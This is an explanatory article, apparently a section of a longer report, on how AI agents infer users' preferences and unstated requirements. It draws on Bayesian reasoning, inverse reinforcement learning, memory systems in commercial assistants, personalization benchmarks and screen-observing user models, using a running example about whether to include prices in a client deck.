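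When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. The added error almost exactly matched the error built into the rule, so their answers must have been nearly perfect without it. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies. The prompts told the models how dependent the reports were, whereas an agent reading a mailbox has to work that out from dates, headers and wording.

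### Where the probabilities come from

The agent isn't given the number four and has to estimate it. Researchers usually get likelihoods from a forward model, which describes how a person with a given goal would act, and then use them to infer the goal from the person's actions. In the model used in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), a person tends to choose actions that make the goal easier to reach, and one parameter sets how consistently they do so. A language model can also supply the likelihoods. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method in which a model role-plays the user under each candidate goal. In the deck example, it would play a manager who wants the prices in and then one who wants them out, and compare how likely each would be to write "send the client the updated deck".

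That method also adds and removes candidate goals as the conversation goes on. This matters because Bayes' rule divides the probability only among the goals on the list. If the manager wants the internal prices replaced with the client's own quote, an agent that considers only two other readings won't discover this however many messages it reads, and may become very confident in one of those two.

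The prior can come from general knowledge. Most managers don't show clients internal prices, so even odds are probably too high for the full deck. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) started with a language model's expectations about people's preferences and updated them with each user's choices. On three of seven datasets, a single observed choice closed the accuracy gap between this system and one that started out uninformed. On three others, the system with the informed prior was still 2 to 4 percentage points ahead at the end. General knowledge seems to matter most when the agent has hardly any evidence about the particular person.

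A model with good probabilities may still combine them badly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight a model gives its initial opinion when a tool or a user proposes an answer. Under Bayes' rule, that weight is 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models tested gave it between 0.20 and 0.65.

For example, suppose the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of leaving the pricing out, then reads an email that is four times likelier if the pricing should stay in. Under Bayes' rule, the odds fall to 9 to 4, so leaving the pricing out is still more likely to be right, at 69%. If the agent gives its starting odds a weight of 0.4, the 9 shrinks to about 2.4, and the same email lowers the probability to 38%, enough to reverse the agent's decision. These numbers may not carry over to guesses about what people want, because arithmetic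 has right answers that a model can check.

*BED-LLM* (2025), which is closer to the agent's situation, found that simply putting past questions and answers in a model's context often led to beliefs inconsistent with those answers. Newer models may do better, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the best of them do when the probabilities are stated explicitly.

### Learning from what people do

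Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is given a reward function, which scores outcomes, and learns behaviour that scores well. The inverse method infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. An agent that studies the manager's old decks to find out what the manager cares about is doing this informally.

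*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches people want coffee in the morning could learn to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot pursue the person's reward instead of adopting it as its own. Second, the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and point out the spare beans.

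Their alternative is now often called an assistance game. The person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If they considered only their own two items, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples, perhaps strongly, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot learns that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, accepting a slightly less efficient choice to give the robot better information about what they value.

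Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from a person steering it around a grid. The robot did better across 500 randomly chosen reward functions when the demonstrations were designed to teach than when they collected the most reward. Doing nothing can also be informative. In a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits instead of picking an ingredient because picking one would be more likely to mislead the robot.

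Most workplace records weren't created to teach anyone. The manager wrote the old emails for colleagues and clients, not for the agent that now learns from them. A manager who knows the agent will look in the folder could take a few seconds to name a file "client version, no prices", which would help the agent more than a dozen old decks. But naming the file this way is a form of communication, so an agent that relies on it isn't working everything out by itself.

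### What people leave undisturbed

Even when an agent hasn't watched anyone, it can learn what people want from how they have left things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice asks to go to a purple door, forgetting to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room for some time. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go round it.

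Suppose, for example, that Alice has crossed the room 20 times. Suppose also that someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it on each crossing, while someone who did care would never break it. If Alice didn't care, the chance of the vase surviving all 20 crossings would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. An intact vase is therefore about eight times more likely if she cares, and a robot that started with even odds should now be 89% confident that she does. After only two crossings, it should be 55% confident. If Alice never had any reason to go near the vase, it would be intact whether or not she cared, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

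Shah and colleagues ran into that last case in experiments on small simulated grids. Their robot avoided a vase on Alice's usual route, and it learned to collect apples after observing two in a basket. But when the vase was far from Alice's path and on the robot's, the robot broke it. When the robot wasn't given Alice's starting position, it avoided the vase, because its inference then included routes on which she could have broken it.

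The deck example is similar. If the team has sent this client forty documents and none contained internal prices, that is good evidence of someone keeping them out. But if the team has never sent the client's lawyers anything, the absence of prices in the lawyers' folder is not evidence of anything. An agent that counts absences without checking whether prices could have appeared will treat both folders alike.

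Agents can also misjudge how long people have had to act. When the algorithm overestimated how long Alice had been in the environment, it still learned what not to break, but it inferred that she didn't care much about apples because she had collected only two. A reward inferred from what a person has left alone also tends to favour keeping things as they are, which can conflict with a request, since requests usually call for a change. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the reward for the request, but they suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

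### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

All of these methods assume something about how well people pursue what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens without that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, not the reward function or the planner.

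They make the observer's job as easy as possible by letting it know exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. For example, a manager who has always left prices out of this client's decks might

- want the prices left out and act sensibly on that;
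- have no preference and leave them out from habit;
- want the prices included and consistently do the opposite.

All three explanations predict the same decks, so no number of old decks can decide between them.

The last explanation is absurd, but preferring simpler explanations does little to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Two minus signs, one on what the person wants and one on how they pursue it, turn a sensible explanation into its absurd opposite. They cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The habit explanation may even be shorter than the sensible one, because it only has to describe the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate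 more than what they will pay for wine.

A proof shows that simplicity can't rule out the reversed explanation, as long as the programming language is a reasonable one. This is enough to show that a general preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones has weaker support. It is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann defend with mostly qualitative arguments.

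Economists have a milder version of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward function made by taking the logarithm of each action's probability. It fits the observed behaviour perfectly but differs from the person's true reward, and it can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Experiments that change the circumstances may help. For example, an agent that sees what the manager does when a contract is up for renewal can learn whether the manager always wants prices left out or only usually. This doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the manager could also make a mistake at renewal time.

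An agent often doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity. If the manager wants the usual quarterly deck, the agent can copy what the manager did before without knowing why. The economists' work also points to some predictions about new circumstances that stay the same even when the data don't fully determine what people want. The ambiguity matters when the agent has to decide whether the manager made a mistake, as with the one earlier deck that included prices. An agent that treats the prices as a choice may include them next time, while one that treats them as a slip will leave them out.

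### The assumptions people make about each other

People often agree about what someone wants and whether they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and say that people can't have learned them from observation alone. Human writing is full of explanations of why people did things, so a language model trained on it has probably learned many of these assumptions. A capable model would not infer that the manager wants the opposite of everything they do.

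In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave models 47 choices between groups of sweets and had them compare how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. The correlation was still 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets, a version people also find harder to reason about.

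The same models were much worse at predicting what people would actually do. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which of two gambles a person would take, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. Liu and colleagues note that people also interpret others' behaviour as more rational than it is. The models seem to have learned how people explain each other, including the errors in those explanations. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better.

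Shared assumptions therefore rule out absurd explanations but leave some ordinary ones. A model built on the assumption that people act rationally would tend to interpret the deck with prices as a deliberate choice, and a human colleague might too. The agent needs to know how often this manager forgets to remove slides, which it can't learn from general knowledge about people.

A system could learn how a person's actions relate to what they want, instead of assuming it, by studying cases where it already knows what they wanted. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training on behaviour in tasks with known rewards. In an office, these cases would be slide decks that the manager later recalled or corrected. There may be only a few of them, and the system can't tell a mistake that nobody noticed from a deliberate choice.

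People also improve with practice, which makes older evidence harder to interpret. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning to get it. They prove that some methods are guaranteed to work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. A manager's decks from the first month with a client may reflect what the manager didn't yet know more than what the manager wanted.

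### When the person has not decided

So far the manager has had a goal for the agent to find. If the manager has never thought about whether the client should see prices at renewal, there may be no goal yet. The agent can assign a probability of 0.5 in either situation. The right message could raise that probability to 0.94 or higher if the manager has decided, but otherwise it can at most help the agent predict what the manager will decide.

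Standard theories of choice usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that the person can rank any two options. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) calls this a strong assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning generally also assumes that preferences stay fixed while the observer learns them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) objects that experience and other people keep changing what someone prefers. In its example, a listener chooses rock music at one time and electronic music later. A model that assumes fixed preferences has to treat one of these choices as an error or average the two.

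Asking the user may not settle the goal right away, because the user may not have an answer yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the first draft wrong without knowing why. The assistant asks what tone the user would like, and the user isn't sure. One new draft is too emotional and the next too distant. The user realises only after seeing both that the essay should be revealing but restrained.

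Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that works this way. It starts with a few broad wishes, such as a poem with an animal in it, and can't ask for anything more specific until the assistant mentions it or shows an example. They then trained small models to help the user discover the rest. Some models they hadn't trained mostly asked questions the simulated user couldn't answer, while others did better by offering concrete options. This result follows partly from the study's design, because the simulated user was built to be unable to answer broad questions. Their study with 75 real people is better evidence. Participants were more satisfied with the trained models and finished their writing tasks faster with them.

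The simulated user also has a hidden set of wishes from the start, so it discovers what it wants rather than deciding it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people begin with no direction and form one during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. The wording of a question can also affect the answer, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists among the problems with asking people what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values.

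An agent can allow for this by adding "the manager hasn't decided" to its list of candidate goals. A calendar entry for Thursday marked "discuss renewal pricing" would favour that reading. The agent might then show the manager the deck with and without the prices. If the manager is undecided, the version the agent presents as the default could affect their choice.

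## Memory and past behaviour as signals of what a user prefers

Bayes' rule takes the evidence as given, but an agent's evidence from earlier sessions usually comes from a memory system that keeps part of what happened, rewrites it and drops the rest. When the agent reads "send the client the updated deck", much of what it can know about this manager depends on what that system kept and how it was rewritten.

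### What an assistant writes down

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote these during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It would probably not have recorded that a manager took the prices out of three decks in a row without comment. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which compiles memories from past chats, including things the user mentioned in passing. A more capable version, released on 4 June 2026, also revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

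Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours, and a legacy version for Enterprise customers still does. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the current version saves individual topics during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user explains once how the team defines its metrics, and every quarterly review deck Claude builds afterwards uses those definitions. Saving topics immediately keeps memory current, but a system that waits can compare many chats before inferring a habit.

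Gemini saves entries that users write or dictate, such as "Remember that I don't own a car" (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). It also draws on past chats and, since January 2026, on other Google services that users choose to connect. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) lists Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search.

People can also import memory into Gemini from a rival assistant. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user pastes a prompt from Gemini into the other assistant, which writes out what it remembers, and then pastes the answer back into Gemini. The user can also upload their full chat history. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, presents importing as a way for users to avoid starting over with an assistant that has no information about them.

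A pasted summary contains the other assistant's conclusions without the conversations behind them. A line such as "prefers decks without prices" might record the user's instruction or the assistant's guess, and Gemini couldn't tell which. If the user also imports the chats, the same remark appears in both the chats and the summary, and Gemini might count it twice.

Companies deliberately keep some facts out of an assistant's memory. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religious belief, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks it to. Someone who mentioned a gluten allergy in June may therefore get a recipe for bread in July. If memory doesn't mention an allergy, that is very weak evidence that the user has none.

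### How an entry reaches the answer

Storing an entry doesn't guarantee that the assistant will use it. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a reply, and doesn't search a user's history every time, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude can also search past chats, which shows up in the conversation as a tool call. The companies describe this step only in outline, but researchers have published complete designs. One is PACMEM, a memory system for agents that browse the web, which Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, built alongside a set of test tasks. It works like this:

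1. A language model splits the user's browsing log wherever the user seems to turn to something new, and the system joins related pieces into episodes.
2. The model writes a factual entry for each episode, with a title, times, page addresses and what the user did.
3. The system turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups entries whose numbers are similar. The model then writes a preference entry for each group, such as a favourite site.
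4. When a request arrives, the system picks the six closest entries of each kind. A model scores them from 0 to 10, and the system drops any that score below 5.
5. At most three factual and four preference entries go into the agent's context, next to the request and the page it is looking at.

So an agent with access to a person's whole browsing history works from seven short notes at most. Agents with access to a user's records often see only a small selection like this, because a long history may not fit in the model's context and irrelevant entries make the results worse. When Yang and colleagues raised the limits on how many entries the agent received, success improved at first and then fell.

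The first two steps can lose the user's preferences. Yang and colleagues also tried two memory systems that other researchers had designed for general web tasks. In one case, a user had repeatedly filtered a company's blog by the category "Moloco Ads". Both systems recorded how to find and click a category filter but not which category the user had chosen, so an agent using those notes could filter the blog but wouldn't know which articles the user might like.

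Good summaries help. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash completed 45.3% of the tasks that depended on a preference when they had both preference and factual entries, and 29.6% when they had to read the raw history. Removing the preference entries lowered the figure to 37.5%, and removing the factual entries lowered it to 36.5%, so a record of particular events was at least as useful for working out habits as the system's own description of them.

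OpenAI's demonstrations show the last step, in which the entries shape the reply. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT names the camera, the housing and two kinds of flash from memory, and finds that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes. It recommends the trigger for one of them because the user takes close-up pictures. Because ChatGPT remembered the equipment, the user didn't have to read a long list of compatibility rules. Memory didn't settle which flash the trigger should fit, so ChatGPT stated an assumption that the user can easily correct.

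In another demonstration, ChatGPT plans a few free days in Singapore around the user's interest in wildlife photography, dislike of cramped restaurants and need for strong air conditioning. It then asks for the exact dates and whether the hotel is fixed. The stored preferences apply to any trip, but ChatGPT also needed facts about this particular trip.

### How much each kind of signal shows

An assistant can learn about a preference from an explicit instruction, a correction, a repeated choice, a single choice or a passing remark, listed here roughly from strongest evidence to weakest.

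A manager who writes "never show this client internal prices" almost always means it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* accordingly tells people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT always to keep in mind. The usual problem with such an instruction is that its scope is unclear. The manager may not have considered whether "this client" includes the client's lawyers, or whether the rule still applies when the contract comes up for renewal.

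A correction is good evidence that the agent got something wrong, because the manager is responding to something they have seen, but it is weaker evidence of what the mistake was. If the manager deletes the pricing slides from a draft without comment, the prices may have been confidential or just out of date. A correction with a reason ("not for the client") is nearly as good as an instruction. When such a correction conflicts with an older instruction, the agent should usually follow the correction in similar cases, since the manager may not have foreseen them when writing the instruction.

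The action a user repeats most is often unrelated to their preferences. Yang and colleagues tested a simple program that took whatever a user had clicked or typed most often as the preference. It was right for only 6.9% of requests involving one website and 13.2% of those involving several, mainly because people click most on search buttons, cookie banners and menus. Its accuracy rose to about 40% when the researchers told it which sessions were relevant. It did well only when they also told it what type of preference to look for, scoring 86.0% on single-site requests and 77.6% on multi-site ones. A language model without any of this help scored 61.9% and 67.0%.

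Repeated behaviour at work can reflect a default instead of a preference. A manager may have sent forty slide decks as PDFs because the company template exports them that way, and would be just as happy with another format. Repetition is much stronger evidence of a preference when the person had an alternative and had to make some effort to choose.

An agent can't tell from a single choice, such as including prices in one deck, whether the user has a lasting preference or was responding to the circumstances at the time. Someone who buys a child's bicycle may have a child, or may be buying a birthday present for a nephew.

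Passing remarks are weaker signals still, because people make them for reasons other than informing an assistant. In OpenAI's example, someone who once said they like Thai food asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take the remark into account. This is harmless because the person can ignore the suggestion. But suppose the manager complains after a bad call that clients always haggle over prices. A background process might turn this into "prefers not to discuss prices with clients", which reads like a rule. An agent that sees only the rewritten entry will give it far too much weight. Memory systems can reduce this risk by linking each entry to its source, as PACMEM does with its times and page addresses.

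### Age and setting

Two independent messages were enough, in the earlier example, to make it 94% likely that the manager wanted the prices left out. Suppose those messages are a year old, and there is an even chance that the manager has reconsidered the matter since. If so, the messages are no guide to what the manager decided, and the probability returns to 50%. The agent should average the two cases:

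0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.72

One similar message from yesterday would justify 80%. A recent message from the manager can therefore outweigh two older ones that were equally clear.

Different memories need different rates of decay. A person's location can change overnight, but a vegetarian will probably still be one next year. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT gives the right answer when time should have changed it, and reports that dreaming substantially improves the results. This works best for facts with a natural end, such as a trip. It is harder to tell when a manager has stopped minding whether a client sees prices, because no date marks the change.

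What a user prefers can depend on the audience. The manager may leave prices out of every deck for clients and include them in every deck for the finance team, and an average of the two would suit nobody. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT offers a similar option. This stops one client's habits from affecting another client's deck, but it also stops the agent from carrying over a rule it learned in one project that the manager would apply to every client.

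Recording the setting with the preference would be more precise, but the system has to choose how to describe the setting. Forty decks without prices are consistent with "no prices for this client", "no prices for anyone outside the company" and "no prices in quarterly reviews". These descriptions lead to different choices about whether to include prices in the first deck for the client's lawyers.

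### Tests on browsing histories

Researchers have tested how well agents use this kind of evidence, mostly with browsing histories. Earlier tests used conversation. In PrefEval (2025), for example, models had to infer preferences that users expressed implicitly. *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) argues that browsing is harder to interpret because the agent has to infer preferences from actions without verbal cues.

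A language model generated 50 fictional people and a year of searches, visits, purchases, bookings and reviews for each. About a tenth of the record was cancelled or changed to imitate real life. Each request has three versions. For one request, the clearest version names a medical site and asks for a female doctor near Southside Jacksonville, while the vaguest asks for doctors "in my usual area" who match "my preferred provider gender" at "my preferred website". The agents worked on real websites, and another model judged the results.

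Across the three best models, the success rate fell from 23.8% on the clearest requests to 7.8% on the vaguest. Without any history, no agent completed a vague request. The low score on clear requests matters as much as the drop, because the agents often failed even when they had nothing to infer. When one request mentioned the user's usual capacity, port and budget for an external drive, agents applied the capacity and port but ignored the $120 budget.

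The success rates also look unstable. In three repeat runs, GPT-4.1 succeeded about 2% of the time, compared with 13% in the main experiment, although it scored slightly higher on using the right website and preferences. Those scores, about 0.7 to 0.8 out of 1, are probably the better guide to how much it learned from the history. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. Yang and colleagues later ran PACMEM on the same test with Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded on 16.2% of requests.

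PersonaTrail, a set of tasks by Yang and colleagues, separates requests that require inferring a preference from many sessions, such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy", from those that require finding a past event in the log, such as "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday", which has one right answer. The test has 2,524 requests and 200 invented users. An agent playing each user browsed live websites, visiting five to eight different items that fitted the same preference. The sessions resemble real ones in length and in how often people return to a page.

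With PACMEM, Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right past page in 69.3% of requests involving one website and satisfied the user's preference in 62.7%. On these requests, all six models were better at finding events than at inferring preferences. The gap was largest for the weakest model, which scored 49.8% on events and 21.6% on preferences. An assistant that is good at finding an old email may therefore be noticeably worse at inferring what its user would like. Both kinds of task were much harder when the agent had to visit two or three sites, and Haiku's scores fell to 41.9% and 19.3%.

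A third test, *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026), measures how well an agent performs when it no longer has to infer anything. Its 480 tasks each leave out one or two preferences, such as whether the user drives or cycles for a request to estimate a journey time. The table compares one model's success rate from each test, using the vaguest requests from Persona2Web and single-site preference requests from PersonaTrail.

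| Test and model | No history | Preference inferred from history | With extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona2Web, GPT-4.1 (Kim and colleagues) | 0% | 13% | 27%, given a written profile |
| AdaptArena, Gemini 3 Pro (Shin and colleagues) | 7.7% | 15.6% | 82.9%, told the relevant preference |
| PersonaTrail, Qwen3.6-27B (Yang and colleagues) | 2.0% | 53.6% | 84.5%, given the relevant sessions |

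The jump from 15.6% to 82.9% in AdaptArena suggests that an agent can avoid most of its failures if the user states a preference in a few words. The records did contain the information needed to infer the preferences, since two people who looked at 60 of the recorded sessions, with the stated preferences removed, identified the right preference 86% of the time.

However, this doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro is bad at inference. In the 15.6% condition, software retrieved two earlier sessions, and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, inferred the preference from them. Gemini then worked from GPT-5-nano's description. A common mistake was to interpret a habit of filtering products as a habit of sorting them. The two people were also shown the session, whereas the system had to find it. When Gemini was given the user's complete list of preferences and had to choose the relevant ones itself, it succeeded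 on 68.3% of tasks.

PersonaTrail also suggests that finding the right evidence is difficult, at least on single-site tasks, where giving Qwen the relevant sessions added 31 percentage points. On tasks across several sites, it added less than two. Yang and colleagues used another model to diagnose PACMEM's failures. It attributed 62 to 96% of them to navigation, depending on the model, because it judged the retrieved memory adequate. That fits the multi-site results well but is harder to reconcile with the 31-point gain, and the judge may have too readily classed the memory as adequate.

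As the number of past sessions grew, every system's success rate declined, and the rate at which one of the general-purpose memory systems found past events fell from 34.2% to 4.0%. *APeB* (2026), a test of personalised agents, likewise attributes models' trouble with vague requests mainly to ineffective use of history. Wider access leads to better inference only if retrieval still works well as the material grows.

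These tests favour inference in some ways. Each invented user in PersonaTrail has one stable preference of each type, and every request has an answer in the log. Real people change their minds and ask for things they have never asked for. The tests also penalise agents that ask. Without user history, one of the two agent designs in Persona2Web asked the user to clarify and stopped, which counted as a failure. The other filled the gaps with random values and scored about twice as high on completing the basic task. Larger and newer models than those tested would probably be better at both reading the evidence and using websites.

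### Whether users can correct what the assistant has inferred

An assistant that infers what users want will make mistakes, so it matters whether users can find and fix them. Claude organizes everything in its memory by topic in short files that the user can read, edit or delete. A correction applies to every later conversation. The coding assistant Codex also keeps its memory in text files, which Reece finds fairly transparent.

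ChatGPT gives users a summary of what it remembers, which they can correct, but OpenAI says the summary may omit less relevant or unsuitable details. A list below a reply may also show which chats, files or emails contributed to it, and users can mark a source as irrelevant. This list may not include every factor, so a wrong inference can affect an answer without appearing in the summary or the list.

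Some ChatGPT users preferred the older list of saved memories to the newer memory summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change disruptive. Their saved memories were explicit instructions, the strongest kind of signal, and they wanted them kept as written. ChatGPT users can switch back to the list where that option is available.

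Gemini users can edit the entries they saved themselves. For information from connected apps, Google says Gemini will try to explain what it used, and users can ask if it doesn't. Android Authority found an unreleased "Personal snapshot" setting that sends Gemini the question "What do you know about me?" and lets the user correct the answer. The model writes this answer, so it may leave out an inference that would affect the next task.

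Deleting a memory entry often leaves its source in place. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but removes neither the fact nor the chat it came from. OpenAI tells users who want to fully remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, along with any copies in files, archived chats and connected apps. Deleting the chat alone may not be enough. Claude's memory entries also remain after the user deletes the chat that produced them, although they did not in the legacy version.

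The chat behind a deleted memory entry matters more if the system inferred the entry than if the user dictated it. If the manager deletes "prefers not to discuss prices with clients" but keeps the chat with the complaint, a background process could infer it again. OpenAI similarly warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats when people turn memory off and on again. Writing "I'm happy to discuss prices with clients at renewal" would probably work better than deleting the entry, because the system would then have a clear statement to weigh against the old remark.

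An agent that searches old chats or decks while it works can draw a conclusion about the prices and act on it without storing it, which leaves no entry to correct. The manager could check every memory entry and find nothing wrong, then discover the mistake when the client replies.

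## Files, messages and screens as signals of what a task requires

The manager's files, messages and calendar contain facts that no memory system has stored, such as which deck the manager edited this morning and whether anyone has made a version without prices. An agent can look these up once the request arrives, and it can learn some of them beforehand by watching the manager's screen.

### Searching messages and documents

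An agent usually reaches a company's records through connectors, which let it send commands to other applications. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A connector to the messaging service Slack might offer commands for searching messages, listing a channel's history and looking up a person. The agent chooses the search terms and can search again after seeing the results.

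Search works well if the agent can guess the right words. If it searches the manager's messages for "pricing", it will miss a request to a colleague to keep this client's attention on the product, because that message doesn't mention prices. The agent would find it by reading the whole channel.

In *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared agents that accessed Slack messages through connectors with agents that had direct access to the same messages as files. They built a Slack workspace of about 3,000 messages in 15 channels, linked to code repositories and Google Docs. People led real research projects in it with AI agents as assistants, and wrote or heavily rewrote about 70% of the messages. The researchers then asked various agents 140 questions about the projects. Across seven models, file access raised the overall score by an average of 7.85 points. Agents with files spent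 59% of their tool calls reading and 30% searching, compared with 27% and 51% for agents with connectors.

Claude Opus 5.5, the newest of the seven, gained only one point overall with files. It did slightly worse on most kinds of question but improved from 73% to 85% on questions about patterns in long conversations, such as which team member lets others do the work. There were only 20 such questions, so the gain may be partly luck. Still, it makes sense that reading would help most when no single message contains the answer, which is often true of unstated requirements.

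### Learning from the screen

Connectors give an agent what applications have stored, but not what the manager is looking at now. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that learns about a person by watching their screen. It works like this:

1. When the person types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a vision model describes what is on it and what the person did.
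2. A filter blocks information that the person wouldn't expect the system to keep, such as a bank password.
3. A language model explains what the activity suggests and writes a proposition about the person. It gives the proposition a confidence from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly it will go out of date.
4. The system retrieves earlier propositions on the same subject, favouring recent ones.
5. The model revises them in light of the new evidence and gives them new confidence scores.

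In one example, the system records that a user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. The user then messages recipes to a colleague during a meeting, which also gets a 6. The model combines the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10 without calculating it. If each 6 meant 60%, the observations were independent, and the starting odds were even, Bayes' rule would give about 69%.

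Requests such as "help me with this section" are the best argument for watching the screen, because a model that can't see it has to ask which section the user means. In one example, a model with access to the user model could tell that the user was revising the applications section of a paper, had recently read about calm computing and had an adviser's suggestion to look into, and it drafted a paragraph using all three. An agent could work out which file "the updated deck" means in the same way if the manager had been editing Tuesday's version a few minutes earlier.

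In a test, 18 people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the propositions it produced. They rated 76% accurate, including every proposition with a confidence of 10. A version that didn't retrieve earlier propositions was right about as often (73%), but its confidence scores were much worse. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the proposition was true, 0 if false), was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the full system. Lower scores are better.

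A Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a system would get by giving every proposition a confidence of 76%. When five people let the system watch their screens for five days, 79% of its propositions were accurate, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every proposition 50%. The system's errors came mostly from too little confidence, which is safer than too much, but an agent that relied on its confidence to decide when to ask would ask many unnecessary questions.

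Some errors came from misleading or missing evidence. The system treated the subject of a phishing email as one of the user's interests, with fairly high confidence. Mailboxes contain many things that other people want the user to care about, and an agent has to separate these from what the user does care about. One participant noticed that the system missed everything they did on their phone. If the manager agrees by phone that the client can see the prices, there may be no sign of it on the screen or in the mailbox.

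### Deciding when to speak up

Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses these propositions to offer help unprompted. It makes a suggestion if

p × B − (1 − p) × C₁ > −p × C₂

where p is the probability that the person would find the suggestion useful, B is the benefit if so, C₁ is the cost of an unwelcome interruption, and C₂ is the cost of not making a useful suggestion. Rearranged, this means that Gumbo should speak up whenever p is greater than C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂). Suppose that a warning about the pricing slides would have a benefit of 6, an unnecessary warning would cost 2, and failing to give a useful one would cost 8. The threshold is then 2/16, so the agent should warn the manager even if there is only a 13% chance that the warning is useful.

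A language model estimates all of these numbers, so it may set the threshold far too high if it underestimates the harm of showing the prices. In practice the rule let too many suggestions through, and the researchers had to limit Gumbo to one a minute.

The five participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One of them received a plan for moving house that took account of their roommate, budget and moving date. Another 21% of suggestions were on the right track, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. One participant said they would have preferred Gumbo to ask about their experience with PowerPoint before giving advice. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and the models are now old.

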